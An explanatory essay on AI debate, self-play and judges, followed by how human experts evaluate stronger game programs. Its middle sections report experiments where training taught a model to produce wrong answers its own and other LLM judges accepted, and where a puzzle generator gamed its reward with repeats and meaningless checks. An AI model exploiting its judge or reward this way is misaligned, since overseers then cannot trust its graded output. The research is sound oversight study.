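Counting prime numbers shows how the debaters can do most of the computation for the judge. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count. Alice splits that half again, and after at most 20 steps, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that one number is prime. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

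The theorem assumes perfect debaters with unlimited time to find their arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that, for questions with a suitable debate procedure, the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when the debaters' computing time is limited. Neither result shows that people judge well enough for the theory to apply.

### A debate about a hidden picture

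Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognize a digit from a few bright pixels chosen at random. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a bright pixel to the judge.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to change the claim | Honest wins, liar's claim fixed |
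|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest side did much better when the liar had to name a false digit in advance. Without this rule, the liar could change its claim to fit the pixels already revealed. Most of the lies that still worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for instance, was easy to pass off as an 8, because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels and the honest one could not show the dark spots where an 8 would have had ink. The rules of the debate, rather than the debaters' skill, determined which lies the honest side could refute.

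The debaters chose pixels by tree search against a fixed judge instead of learning from self-play. The experiment therefore measures how often honesty wins under strong play, but it doesn't show that training would produce honest debaters. Debaters who argue in sentences can also present false evidence, which isn't possible when the only evidence is revealed pixels.

### Training models to win debates

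In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested the effect of having language models learn from the judge's verdicts. Each debate was about a hard multiple-choice question on a short story. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages of it that the debaters quoted. Each debater gave an opening speech, read the opponent's, and then gave a second speech.

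The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on verdicts from earlier debates. It gave the probability that each side was right. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model that had first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4.

During self-play, the program wrote two alternative speeches at each of its turns and continued the debate from both. The reward r for a speech was the judge's average final confidence in that side. This is much like grading a move in a board game by rollouts. The researchers turned the two rewards into a probability that the first speech is better:

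P = 1 / (1 + e^{−7(r₁ − r₂)})

If the average confidence is 0.7 after one speech and 0.6 after the other, P is 0.67. Training then moved the model's own preference between the speeches towards P, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

During training, the model's estimated win rate against an average version of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points. This gain is small, but it came from the debaters getting better at winning, and neither they nor the judge had been rewarded for reaching the right answer.

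For comparison, the researchers trained a "consultant", a model that argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The assigned answer was correct half the time. They presented the consultant's speeches to the judge in three ways. The accuracies in the table are averages over different stages of training.

| Format | What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
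| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two scores combined afterwards | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having seen the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Training also made the consultant more convincing. The judge accepted its side 36 percent of the time at first and about half the time by the end, but became no more accurate. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant seems to have quoted less, and almost all the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debater's methods also worked on a judge it had not trained with. Across versions of the debater, the win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultant.

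These results support having an opponent, but not quite for the reason in the original proposal. Most of the advantage over a single consultant came from showing the judge both sides, which double consultancy does without any replies. Judges were just as accurate in debates with one speech each, where nobody could refute anything, as in debates with two. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation affected the verdicts, so the assumption about lies and refutations remains largely untested by this experiment.

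The judge was at a disadvantage because it had not read the story, but it could understand any passage that a debater quoted. This is different from being unable to follow the reasoning, and Arnesen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefits of debate on reading tasks did not carry over to other tasks. They also leave open whether stronger debaters would learn to confuse the judge with long, tangled arguments.

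### Rewarding the preferred response

A judge can also compare two responses without any debate between them. The usual training method gives each response a single score, which, like an Elo rating, can't represent a cycle of preferences. Yet cycles arise easily when several people act as judges. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

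*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) compares responses with each other instead of scoring each one separately. The policy produces several responses to the same request, and the reward for each is the rate at which the judge prefers it to the others. The policy is therefore its own opponent, and a response earns a high reward if it beats the policy's typical responses.

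Suppose a policy gives response A 60 percent of the time and B and C 20 percent each, with the majority preferences above. If we count a comparison between identical responses as half a win, the expected rewards are:

- for A, 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.50;
- for B, 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.43;
- for C, 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.57.

C has the highest reward because it beats the most common response. As C becomes more common, B becomes more rewarding, and so on. If the policy gives each response a third of the time, all three earn 0.50. This mixture is an equilibrium because no alternative is preferred to it more than half the time, so the method has a well-defined goal even when no response is best. Training can still cycle around the equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors.

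The average reward stays at 0.50, as in any self-play against an exact copy, so it doesn't measure progress. A preference rate is also a proxy, because a wrong answer that the judge prefers earns more than a correct one.

### When the judge prefers wrong answers

Language models are convenient judges because they are cheap and can work without breaks, but superficial features can mislead them. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 150 comparisons designed to test whether length, formatting or tone would sway them. The models chose correctly between 36 and 54 percent of the time on average, no better than guessing. With a written list of criteria, they reached 64 to 84 percent. The researchers picked these cases for their difficulty, so the figures don't measure how often judges err on ordinary answers.

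Self-play makes such errors more serious, because the program can learn to produce whatever the judge gets wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this using grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection, whose known answers were hidden from the judge. The model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question and graded them itself. Training then made it more likely to give the kind of answer it had accepted than the kind it had rejected.

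The model judged its own answers to 1,319 arithmetic test questions. The share it accepted rose from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, while the share that was correct went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent.

A short calculation shows where the gap comes from. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate p is then

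p = a t + (1 − a) f

Subtracting a from both sides gives the amount by which the judge overstates accuracy:

p − a = (1 − a) f − a (1 − t)

The first term counts the wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts the correct answers that it rejects. Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and t was 0.964, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. The judge therefore overstated accuracy by about 51 percentage points before training and by about 74 points afterward. Even if it accepted every correct answer after training, it must have accepted about 92 percent of the wrong ones to produce the larger gap.

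The gap can never be larger than 1 − a, here about 0.80. When accuracy is measured at the same time, this limit follows from arithmetic, since no pass rate can exceed 1, though Zhou presents it as a prediction that experiments could refute. The experiment does show how close training came to the limit. The limit is much lower for a program that is usually right. When the model reasoned step by step and got 84 percent of its answers right, the largest possible gap was 0.16, and the gap after training was 0.09.

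Two checks help to identify the cause of the inflation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and changed nothing else in the training, the judge's pass rate stayed level relative to accuracy, and accuracy rose by about three points. So the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts rather than from the training algorithm. In the second check, a frozen copy of the original judge graded wrong answers to a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 65 percent of those written before training and 89 percent of those written after. The model was making about as many mistakes as before, but the new ones were more convincing. They were also shorter on average, so the judge was not simply favoring longer answers.

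### Why more judges did not help

Zhou used several judges from other companies to grade the same answers and see whether they would catch these mistakes. The model was not trained against these judges. The table shows the results from one of three training runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
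| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

If the three judges in the last row had made their mistakes independently, all three would have accepted a wrong answer 48 percent of the time after training (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). They did so 55 percent of the time, and 65 percent on average over the three runs, because they tended to accept the same wrong answers.

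Zhou explains this by supposing that each judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest, then each judge accepts half of the wrong answers overall. Three independent judges with that error rate would unanimously accept one wrong answer in eight, but these three would unanimously accept about one in four (the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³). If training then made every wrong answer look plausible, they would unanimously accept just over half. Changing the number of votes needed would not solve the problem, because more plausible answers get more votes, which helps them under any sensible voting rule.

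Using the panel's verdict as the reward led to worse results. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. A larger model not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, 85 percent instead of 56 percent.

### Making the judge answer first

The same small model could solve 93 percent of these problems when allowed to reason, so it could have caught most of the wrong answers, but seeing an answer seems to have made it more likely to agree. Telling it to recompute the solution before grading did not help much, since it still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers in a sample.

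Zhou then had the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the answer it had been shown, and accept only if the two matched. The judge accepted 1.2 percent of the wrong answers in the same sample. Hiding the proposed answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about as well on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97 percent of the correct answers.

A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake as the policy. With an error rate of 7 percent, it can accept wrong answers in at most 7 percent of cases, and in far fewer if its mistakes usually differ from the policy's. The acceptance rate was 71.9 percent, about ten times this limit, so the judge can't have solved the problems independently, despite the instruction to recompute.

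When this stricter judge supplied the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during three short training runs, so the reward no longer encouraged convincing mistakes. However, the model's accuracy at arithmetic stayed level.

The method also requires a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming tasks by having judges choose the best of 16 candidate programs. The smallest judge approved its chosen programs 59 percentage points more often than they passed the real tests. The gap widened to 64 points when that judge had to write a solution first, because its solutions were mostly wrong. For a judge nearly five times as large, writing a solution first narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23. A judge weaker than the player would also reject correct answers that it could not find, so this method can't by itself reward play beyond the judge's level.

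The evidence is also limited because it comes from one preprint by a single author, most of the training used school mathematics, and the largest gaps appeared when the model's reasoning was switched off. In a repetition with Gemma as both player and judge, three of five runs showed the same inflation. The experiments show that self-play can exploit a judge badly without any warning in the reward, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary training. They also did not test debate, since no opponent was present to point out the mistakes.

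### Filtering the tasks

Yu and colleagues found in their survey that most self-play research on language models focuses on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Even on these tasks, training can collapse if the program also invents its own tasks. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the remedy is to control which tasks enter training.

In the experiments, one model alternated between proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicted the output. A filter ran each program twice and kept it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. The solver made 16 attempts at each task. Each attempt earned a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with the solver's other attempts.

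Rewarding attempts for agreeing with each other is risky because it can reinforce a wrong answer. If ten of 16 attempts give the wrong answer 7 and six give the right answer 8, each attempt that answers 7 receives a reward of 10/16 and each that answers 8 receives 6/16. Training then makes 7 more common, and eventually all 16 attempts may give that answer and receive the full reward. The table shows how the filter affected accuracy on Python programs and on a simpler language of arithmetic formulas whose outputs are never ambiguous.

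| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy on Python programs | Accuracy on formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| True output | Off | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | Under 1% | 18–38% |
| Before training | – | About 14% | About 53% |

With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding the true output. Without it, even rewarding the true output failed on Python, because the proposer filled the training data with programs whose results depended on chance details of the computer. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is enough without a filter, but their own formula experiment limits that conclusion, since the reward for true outputs did not collapse there. The tasks in that language were unambiguous from the start, so there was little to filter out.

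Small leaks in the filter were hard to notice. When it let through 5 percent of the programs it should have rejected, accuracy on new Python tasks fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. But on the training tasks, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. When the filter let through 40 percent, accuracy on new tasks of the same kind fell to 0.4 percent. An average over a wider mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so it did not show the collapse.

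The filter checks that a task has one definite answer, but not whether the solver found it or whether the task was worth learning from. Zhou's arithmetic problems were all unambiguous and would have passed the filter, yet the model still learned to deceive its judge. Zhou rewarded the judge's verdict on a single answer rather than agreement among 16, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that unambiguous tasks don't make an unreliable judge safe. Running an essay or debate task twice proves nothing, so the filter has no obvious equivalent for those tasks.

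### Turning writing into a game with a known answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, tried to give open-ended tasks a result that a computer can check. Their method, SpyRL, adapts a party game in which one player secretly has different information from the rest. To practise summarizing, four copies of a model receive a complete report, and a fifth, the "spy", receives one with 20 percent of the text missing. Each copy writes a summary, reads the other summaries, and votes on which copy was the spy.

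The program that sets up the game knows who the spy is, so it can check each vote exactly. A voter earns 1 for identifying the spy and 0 otherwise. The reward for writing depends on the votes a summary attracts. Let m_s be the number of votes for the spy, m_j the number for ordinary player j, and m̄ the average for the four ordinary players. The rewards are

spy: −β (m_s − m̄)

player j: (β/4)(m_s − m̄) − λ (m_j − m̄)

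The constants β and λ weight the two kinds of comparison. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, one ordinary player gets two, and the other three get none. Then m̄ is 0.5 and the spy's reward is −2.5. The ordinary player with two votes receives 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875, and the other three receive 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero. A player with the full report still loses reward if its summary looks as though something was missing.

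In a blind comparison, ten doctoral students ranked stories from the model trained with SpyRL above the original model's 80 percent of the time on one set of prompts and 85 percent on another. In mathematics, where the tests have known answers, accuracy on one standard set rose from 68.2 to 79.5 percent. It rose only to 71.6 percent when all players received the same information, and to 72.3 percent when the voters were not trained along with the writers. The hidden difference in information and the training of the voters therefore both seem to matter.

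Wang and colleagues describe the reward as verifiable, but only the reward for voting is. A writer's reward depends on other models' suspicions, and they label it non-verifiable in their own algorithm. To check whether these suspicions track quality, they had GPT-4o rank the texts from 100 games of each kind. Texts with more votes received worse rankings on average. This is useful evidence, but it compares one set of model judges with another. Zhou's experiments show that judges from different families can make the same mistakes, and five voters with the same weaknesses would not correct each other.

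The game also rewards only the qualities that help voters find the spy. A summary with gaps may give its author away, but a false statement that sounds right may attract no votes. In story writing, the missing text is part of the prompt, so a dull story that uses the whole prompt could look less suspicious than an original one that uses only half. The students' preference for SpyRL's stories suggests that this was not a serious problem in practice. The students ranked stories on originality, emotion, coherence and consistency, but did not check summaries for errors. The automatic test for summaries measured overlap with a reference text, and a summary can share most of the reference's wording but still get a crucial number wrong.

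## How human experts evaluate the moves of stronger players

In Zhou's programming experiments, judges that couldn't solve a problem were poor graders of other programs' solutions. Human experts face the same difficulty once a program plays better than they do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would score about one point against it in 1,600 games.

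An expert who disagrees with a higher-rated program about a move is probably wrong, but the rating gap doesn't prove it for any particular move. That requires testing the move itself, and by the mid-1990s backgammon players had a standard way to do so.

### Grading a move by rollout

A backgammon rollout usually consists of several thousand games for each candidate move, with new dice each time and one program choosing the moves for both sides. In Tesauro's description, how serious a mistake is depends on how far the move's average result falls below the best move's. The averages are in points because some wins count double.

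The number of games limits how small a difference the method can detect. If the two sides have equal chances and a quarter of all games end in a double win, a single result has a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about 1.3 points. With 5,000 games for each of two moves, luck typically shifts the difference between their averages by about 0.026 points. A real difference of 0.1 points would be obvious, but detecting one of 0.01 would take about 140,000 games per move.

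One clear advantage of rollouts over a network's estimate is that every game continues until the rules decide the winner. The program still makes mistakes, but it makes them for both sides and after every candidate move, so many should cancel. Tesauro reports that even rollouts by Expert Backgammon, a commercial program that did not play at expert level, were reliable in most ordinary positions, though less so for decisions about doubling the stakes. Experts trusted rollouts by TD-Gammon, a much stronger program, almost all the time.

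The errors don't cancel if one move leads to positions that the program plays badly for one side only. Suppose a move is worth 0.20 points with good play, but the program later loses 0.15 of that, while a simpler alternative is worth 0.12. The rollout would score the moves 0.05 and 0.12 and rank the worse move first. Playing more games would make the scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

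An expert can help by knowing which positions the program mishandles. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games and found its technique imperfect when it had to bring its pieces home past an *anchor*, a point that the opponent holds with two or more pieces. An analyst therefore has reason to distrust a rollout in which one of the moves leads to such a position.

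### Slotting and Sylvester's double four

For about 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts played opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by *slotting*, using the 1 to move a single piece from their 6 point to their 5 point. The opponent had a good chance of hitting this piece and sending it back to the far end of the board. If the opponent missed, the player could quickly build a strong position around it. The alternative was *splitting*, using the 1 to separate the two rearmost pieces by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point.

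In 1992, Bill Robertie published an article on TD-Gammon that included a rollout in which splitting did better than slotting. A few top players tried splitting and had some notable tournament successes, and others then adopted it. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

The tournament results are weaker evidence than the rollout, since dice affect every game and the players who tried splitting were already strong. The rollout compared the two moves over many more games, from positions that differ only in the placement of two pieces. Decades of near-unanimous expert opinion was a poor guide, perhaps because players had learned the move from each other without each testing it themselves. Like the panel of judges in Zhou's experiments, they could all make the same mistake.

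Experts can be just as united about a complicated position. In the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled a double four, which gave him four moves of four spaces each. He moved two pieces from his 8 point to his 4 point, hitting an opposing piece, and two from his 11 point to his 7 point. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved of the play.

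TD-Gammon's choice matched the first half of the play but used the other two fours to advance the rear anchor from the 21 point to the 17 point. This went against the traditional expert view that the 21 point was a better defensive anchor and the 7 point a better place to block the opponent. In a long rollout, TD-Gammon's choice scored nearly a tenth of a point better. Most experts accepted the result, and many decided that they had undervalued the 17 point in general.

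TD-Gammon both proposed this move and ran the rollout, so the test was not independent. If its network overrated the 17-point anchor, it might also have defended badly against that anchor in the rollout games. A rollout by a different program would have been a stronger check. TD-Gammon's rollout is still better evidence than the commentators' approval, which was based on the principles in dispute.

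### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised Lee and the commentators. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call it exceptionally strong and a prominent example of knowledge found only in a machine in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

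That number describes human habits, not the quality of the move, since terrible moves are also very unlikely. AlphaGo still chose the move because its search rated the resulting positions highly. Like the number, the commentators' surprise showed that the move broke with human practice, but not whether it was good.

AlphaGo won the game, but the win is only weak evidence about the quality of move 37. Suppose we think it equally likely that the move left AlphaGo with an 80 percent or a 70 percent chance of winning. A win is slightly more likely in the first case, so seeing one should raise our confidence in that case from 50 to just 53 percent. The win is evidence about all of AlphaGo's and Lee's moves together, not about move 37 alone.

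A better test would have a strong program play many games from the position after move 37 and from the position after the best alternative. If the true chances of winning were 55 and 50 percent, it would take about 800 games from each position to detect the difference reliably. Go has no dice, so the program would have to vary its moves at random. The program's errors would affect the results, as in backgammon, and the ring attack showed that several leading Go programs can have the same weakness.

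Some experts drew sweeping conclusions from losing to AlphaGo. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie as saying after his 2017 defeat that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". He also said that computers had shown humans to be completely wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that AlphaGo Zero's network, which had never seen a human game, chose the professional's move in about half of positions. In chess, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be recovered accurately from AlphaZero's network, though it too learned only from self-play. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that some recent shifts in Go openings look less "alien" in historical context.

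### Grading human moves with an engine

Researchers also use programs to grade people. For each move in a recorded game, an *engine*, meaning a program used for analysis, evaluates the move it prefers and the move the human played. The loss is

L = E(best move) − E(move played)

where E is the engine's evaluation. If the engine rates its preferred move at half a pawn in the player's favour and the played move at a fifth of a pawn, the loss is 0.3 pawns. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used average losses of this kind in 2006 to compare world chess champions from different eras. In 2011, Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth estimated players' ratings from their moves alone, using a model of how likely a player of a given skill is to choose each move.

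This method assumes that the engine ranks the moves correctly, or at least that its errors favour no particular player. Otherwise, a champion whose style resembles the engine's may look more accurate than an equally strong one. Tesauro saw the same problem when he tested backgammon networks against his own choices. The effect of a mistake also depends on the position. A player who is a queen ahead can give up half a pawn without affecting the result, but the same mistake in a balanced endgame may turn a draw into a loss.

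Average loss also doesn't account for how hard the positions were. Suppose one player exchanges pieces quickly and loses 0.05 pawns per move, as does the opponent. Another creates complications and loses 0.20 per move, but the opponent loses 0.30. The first player looks four times as accurate, although only the second loses less than the opponent. Comparisons between eras are especially prone to this error, because opening fashions change how complicated the games are.

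Comparisons before and after a single event are more reliable. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of individual decisions in human Go was fairly stable until a free deep-learning program appeared in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

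Shin and colleagues found a natural experiment to test whether the program caused the improvement, since the timing alone doesn't show this. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Players could have improved just by memorizing the program's preferred moves. *Hybrid social learning* reports that human moves gradually came to match those of a program like AlphaGo Zero more often over 300 years of recorded games, and that the match rate rose steeply after 2017. If the engine that grades the games is similar to the one that players study, copying will raise their grades even if they don't understand the moves. But Shin and colleagues also found that better decisions went together with more novel play, which is harder to explain by the copying of established lines.

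### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested whether experts can learn from a stronger player. They searched AlphaZero's chess network for ideas missing from human games, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The search began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones that its search had considered. Let z⁺_t and z⁻_t be the network's internal activity after t moves of the chosen and the worse continuation, each written as a list of numbers. A concept is a list of weights v, with as small a total size as possible, such that

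v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The weights therefore represent something more present in the plan AlphaZero chose than in the plan it rejected. For ideas about preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues next tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it played better in new positions of the same type. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. They also discarded 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns from human games could explain them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

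Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved these puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
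| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The success rate rose from 25 to 47 percent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. However, if each concept counts as one observation, the changes varied enough between concepts that the standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but it is much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

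The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so a grandmaster who found a different move of equal value would have scored nothing. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

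One example shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. A player chose the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, although the detour seems to achieve nothing. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better after this sacrifice if the pawn has advanced, but is lost if the pawn is still on its original square.

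The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, and called one of the ideas useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues still found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for a concept had in common. They wrote the descriptions of the concepts themselves and warn that these may be incomplete.

### Brilliant moves

Chess players admire some winning moves far more than others. Annotators mark the most admired with two exclamation points, meaning "brilliant". Win rate can't explain this preference, since an obvious recapture may be just as likely to win as a surprising sacrifice.

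Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 8,574 games annotated by users of the website Lichess, who had marked 820 moves as brilliant. They analysed each annotated move with the network of Leela Chess Zero and with Maia, a network trained to predict the moves of ordinary human players. They ran searches of five sizes with each network, from ten positions to 100,000, and trained a classifier on the shape and evaluations of the resulting search trees.

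The classifier was right 79 percent of the time in a test that weighted brilliant and other moves equally. A simpler classifier that used only the estimated chances of winning from the largest searches reached 61 percent. Moves that people called brilliant tended to look poor in a short search and very good in a long one. When Zaidi and Guerzhoy changed the input so that Maia appeared to rate a move as hopeless, the classifier became more likely to label it brilliant. The effect was small, about 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, but consistent with the idea that a brilliant move must be hard to see.

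The classifier would be much less useful on whole games, because brilliant moves are rare. It recognized 71 percent of brilliant moves and wrongly flagged 15 percent of other moves. If one move in a hundred were brilliant and these rates stayed the same, only about 5 percent of the moves it flagged would be brilliant. The labels came from anonymous website users, and Zaidi and Guerzhoy note that experts might judge differently.

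### Training a program to compose puzzles

Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, used a related measure of surprise as a reward. They trained a network on puzzles from Lichess, then used reinforcement learning with this reward to make its puzzles more creative. The network outputs whole positions, and no opponent or game result can be used to judge whether a position is interesting.

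The program earned a reward of 1 if the position passed two tests, 0 if it was legal but failed either one, and −2 if it was illegal. The first test required the best move's estimated chance of winning to exceed the second-best move's by a wide margin, so that the puzzle had only one solution. The second required the solution to be counter-intuitive, as measured mainly by the search depth at which the chess engine Stockfish first found it, with a small deduction for capturing material. Before training began, the researchers set the weights in this formula using 84 examples that they had selected by hand as surprising or not, so the reward depended partly on human judgment.

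The program soon found ways to earn the reward without composing good puzzles. It produced the same puzzle repeatedly, filled the board with extra pieces, and gave the defender meaningless checks that made the position harder for engines but no more interesting. Feng and colleagues responded by rewarding only positions that differed from earlier ones, giving no reward to boards with too many pieces, and penalizing departures from the original network. The share of positions that passed both tests rose from 0.22 to 2.5 percent.

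Eight strong players rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. One source was a "booklet" of puzzles that experienced players had picked from the highest-scoring computer compositions. Another was the trained program's output, ranked by reward.

| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
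| Booklet | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
| Program, selected by reward | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

Feng and colleagues emphasize that the booklet puzzles scored higher than the book puzzles for creativity, but the difference is only 0.09 and the ratings had standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.39. The comparison with the automatically selected puzzles is more informative. Those puzzles scored higher than the Lichess puzzles on everything except realism, so the reward captured part of what players enjoy. The booklet puzzles scored higher than the automatically selected ones, which suggests that the human selectors noticed qualities the reward didn't measure, though the booklet puzzles also came from several different programs.

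Three specialists reviewed the booklet of chess puzzles: the composition expert Amatzia Avni and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewers rarely agreed on the best puzzles, though all three praised one in which White leaves both rooks open to capture and then quietly moves the queen to the far corner. Sadler disliked positions that could not plausibly arise in a game, while Levitt judged puzzles by qualities such as paradox, geometry and depth. Levitt thought the endgame compositions were not yet good enough to win prizes, and the reviewers found some puzzles trivial or unrealistic.

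The experts were asked to choose their favourites and explain the appeal, and the team that built the system published the review, so the praise should carry less weight than the criticism. Their disagreement about beauty may simply reflect different tastes, whereas a disagreement about whether a move wins would mean that at least one expert was wrong. Averaging their beauty scores would hide any difference in taste.

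### What experts can and cannot judge

Experts are good at finding the kinds of positions that a program plays badly. Woolsey conceded that TD-Gammon's general judgment was far better than his own, but he could still find technical positions where a person could calculate a better play. Kellin Pelrine could exploit KataGo's weakness by hand, though only after another program had revealed it. Both could check their claims, Woolsey by calculating and Pelrine by winning games.

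Human experts also recognize style well but can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Garry Kasparov was so astonished by the patient positional play of IBM's computer Deep Blue in the second game of their 1997 match that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20 years. The play did differ from what he expected of a computer, but that was not evidence that a person had chosen the moves.

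Explanations are most useful when they name something others can test. For example, anyone with an engine can check the claim that AlphaZero's bishop move works because it provokes a pawn advance, by comparing the position with the pawn advanced and with it unmoved. An expert's feeling that a move looks wrong is a good reason to examine it, but the commentators on Sylvester's game felt just as sure of a move that looked right. When two moves differ by a few hundredths of a point, an expert's opinion adds little to a careful rollout.
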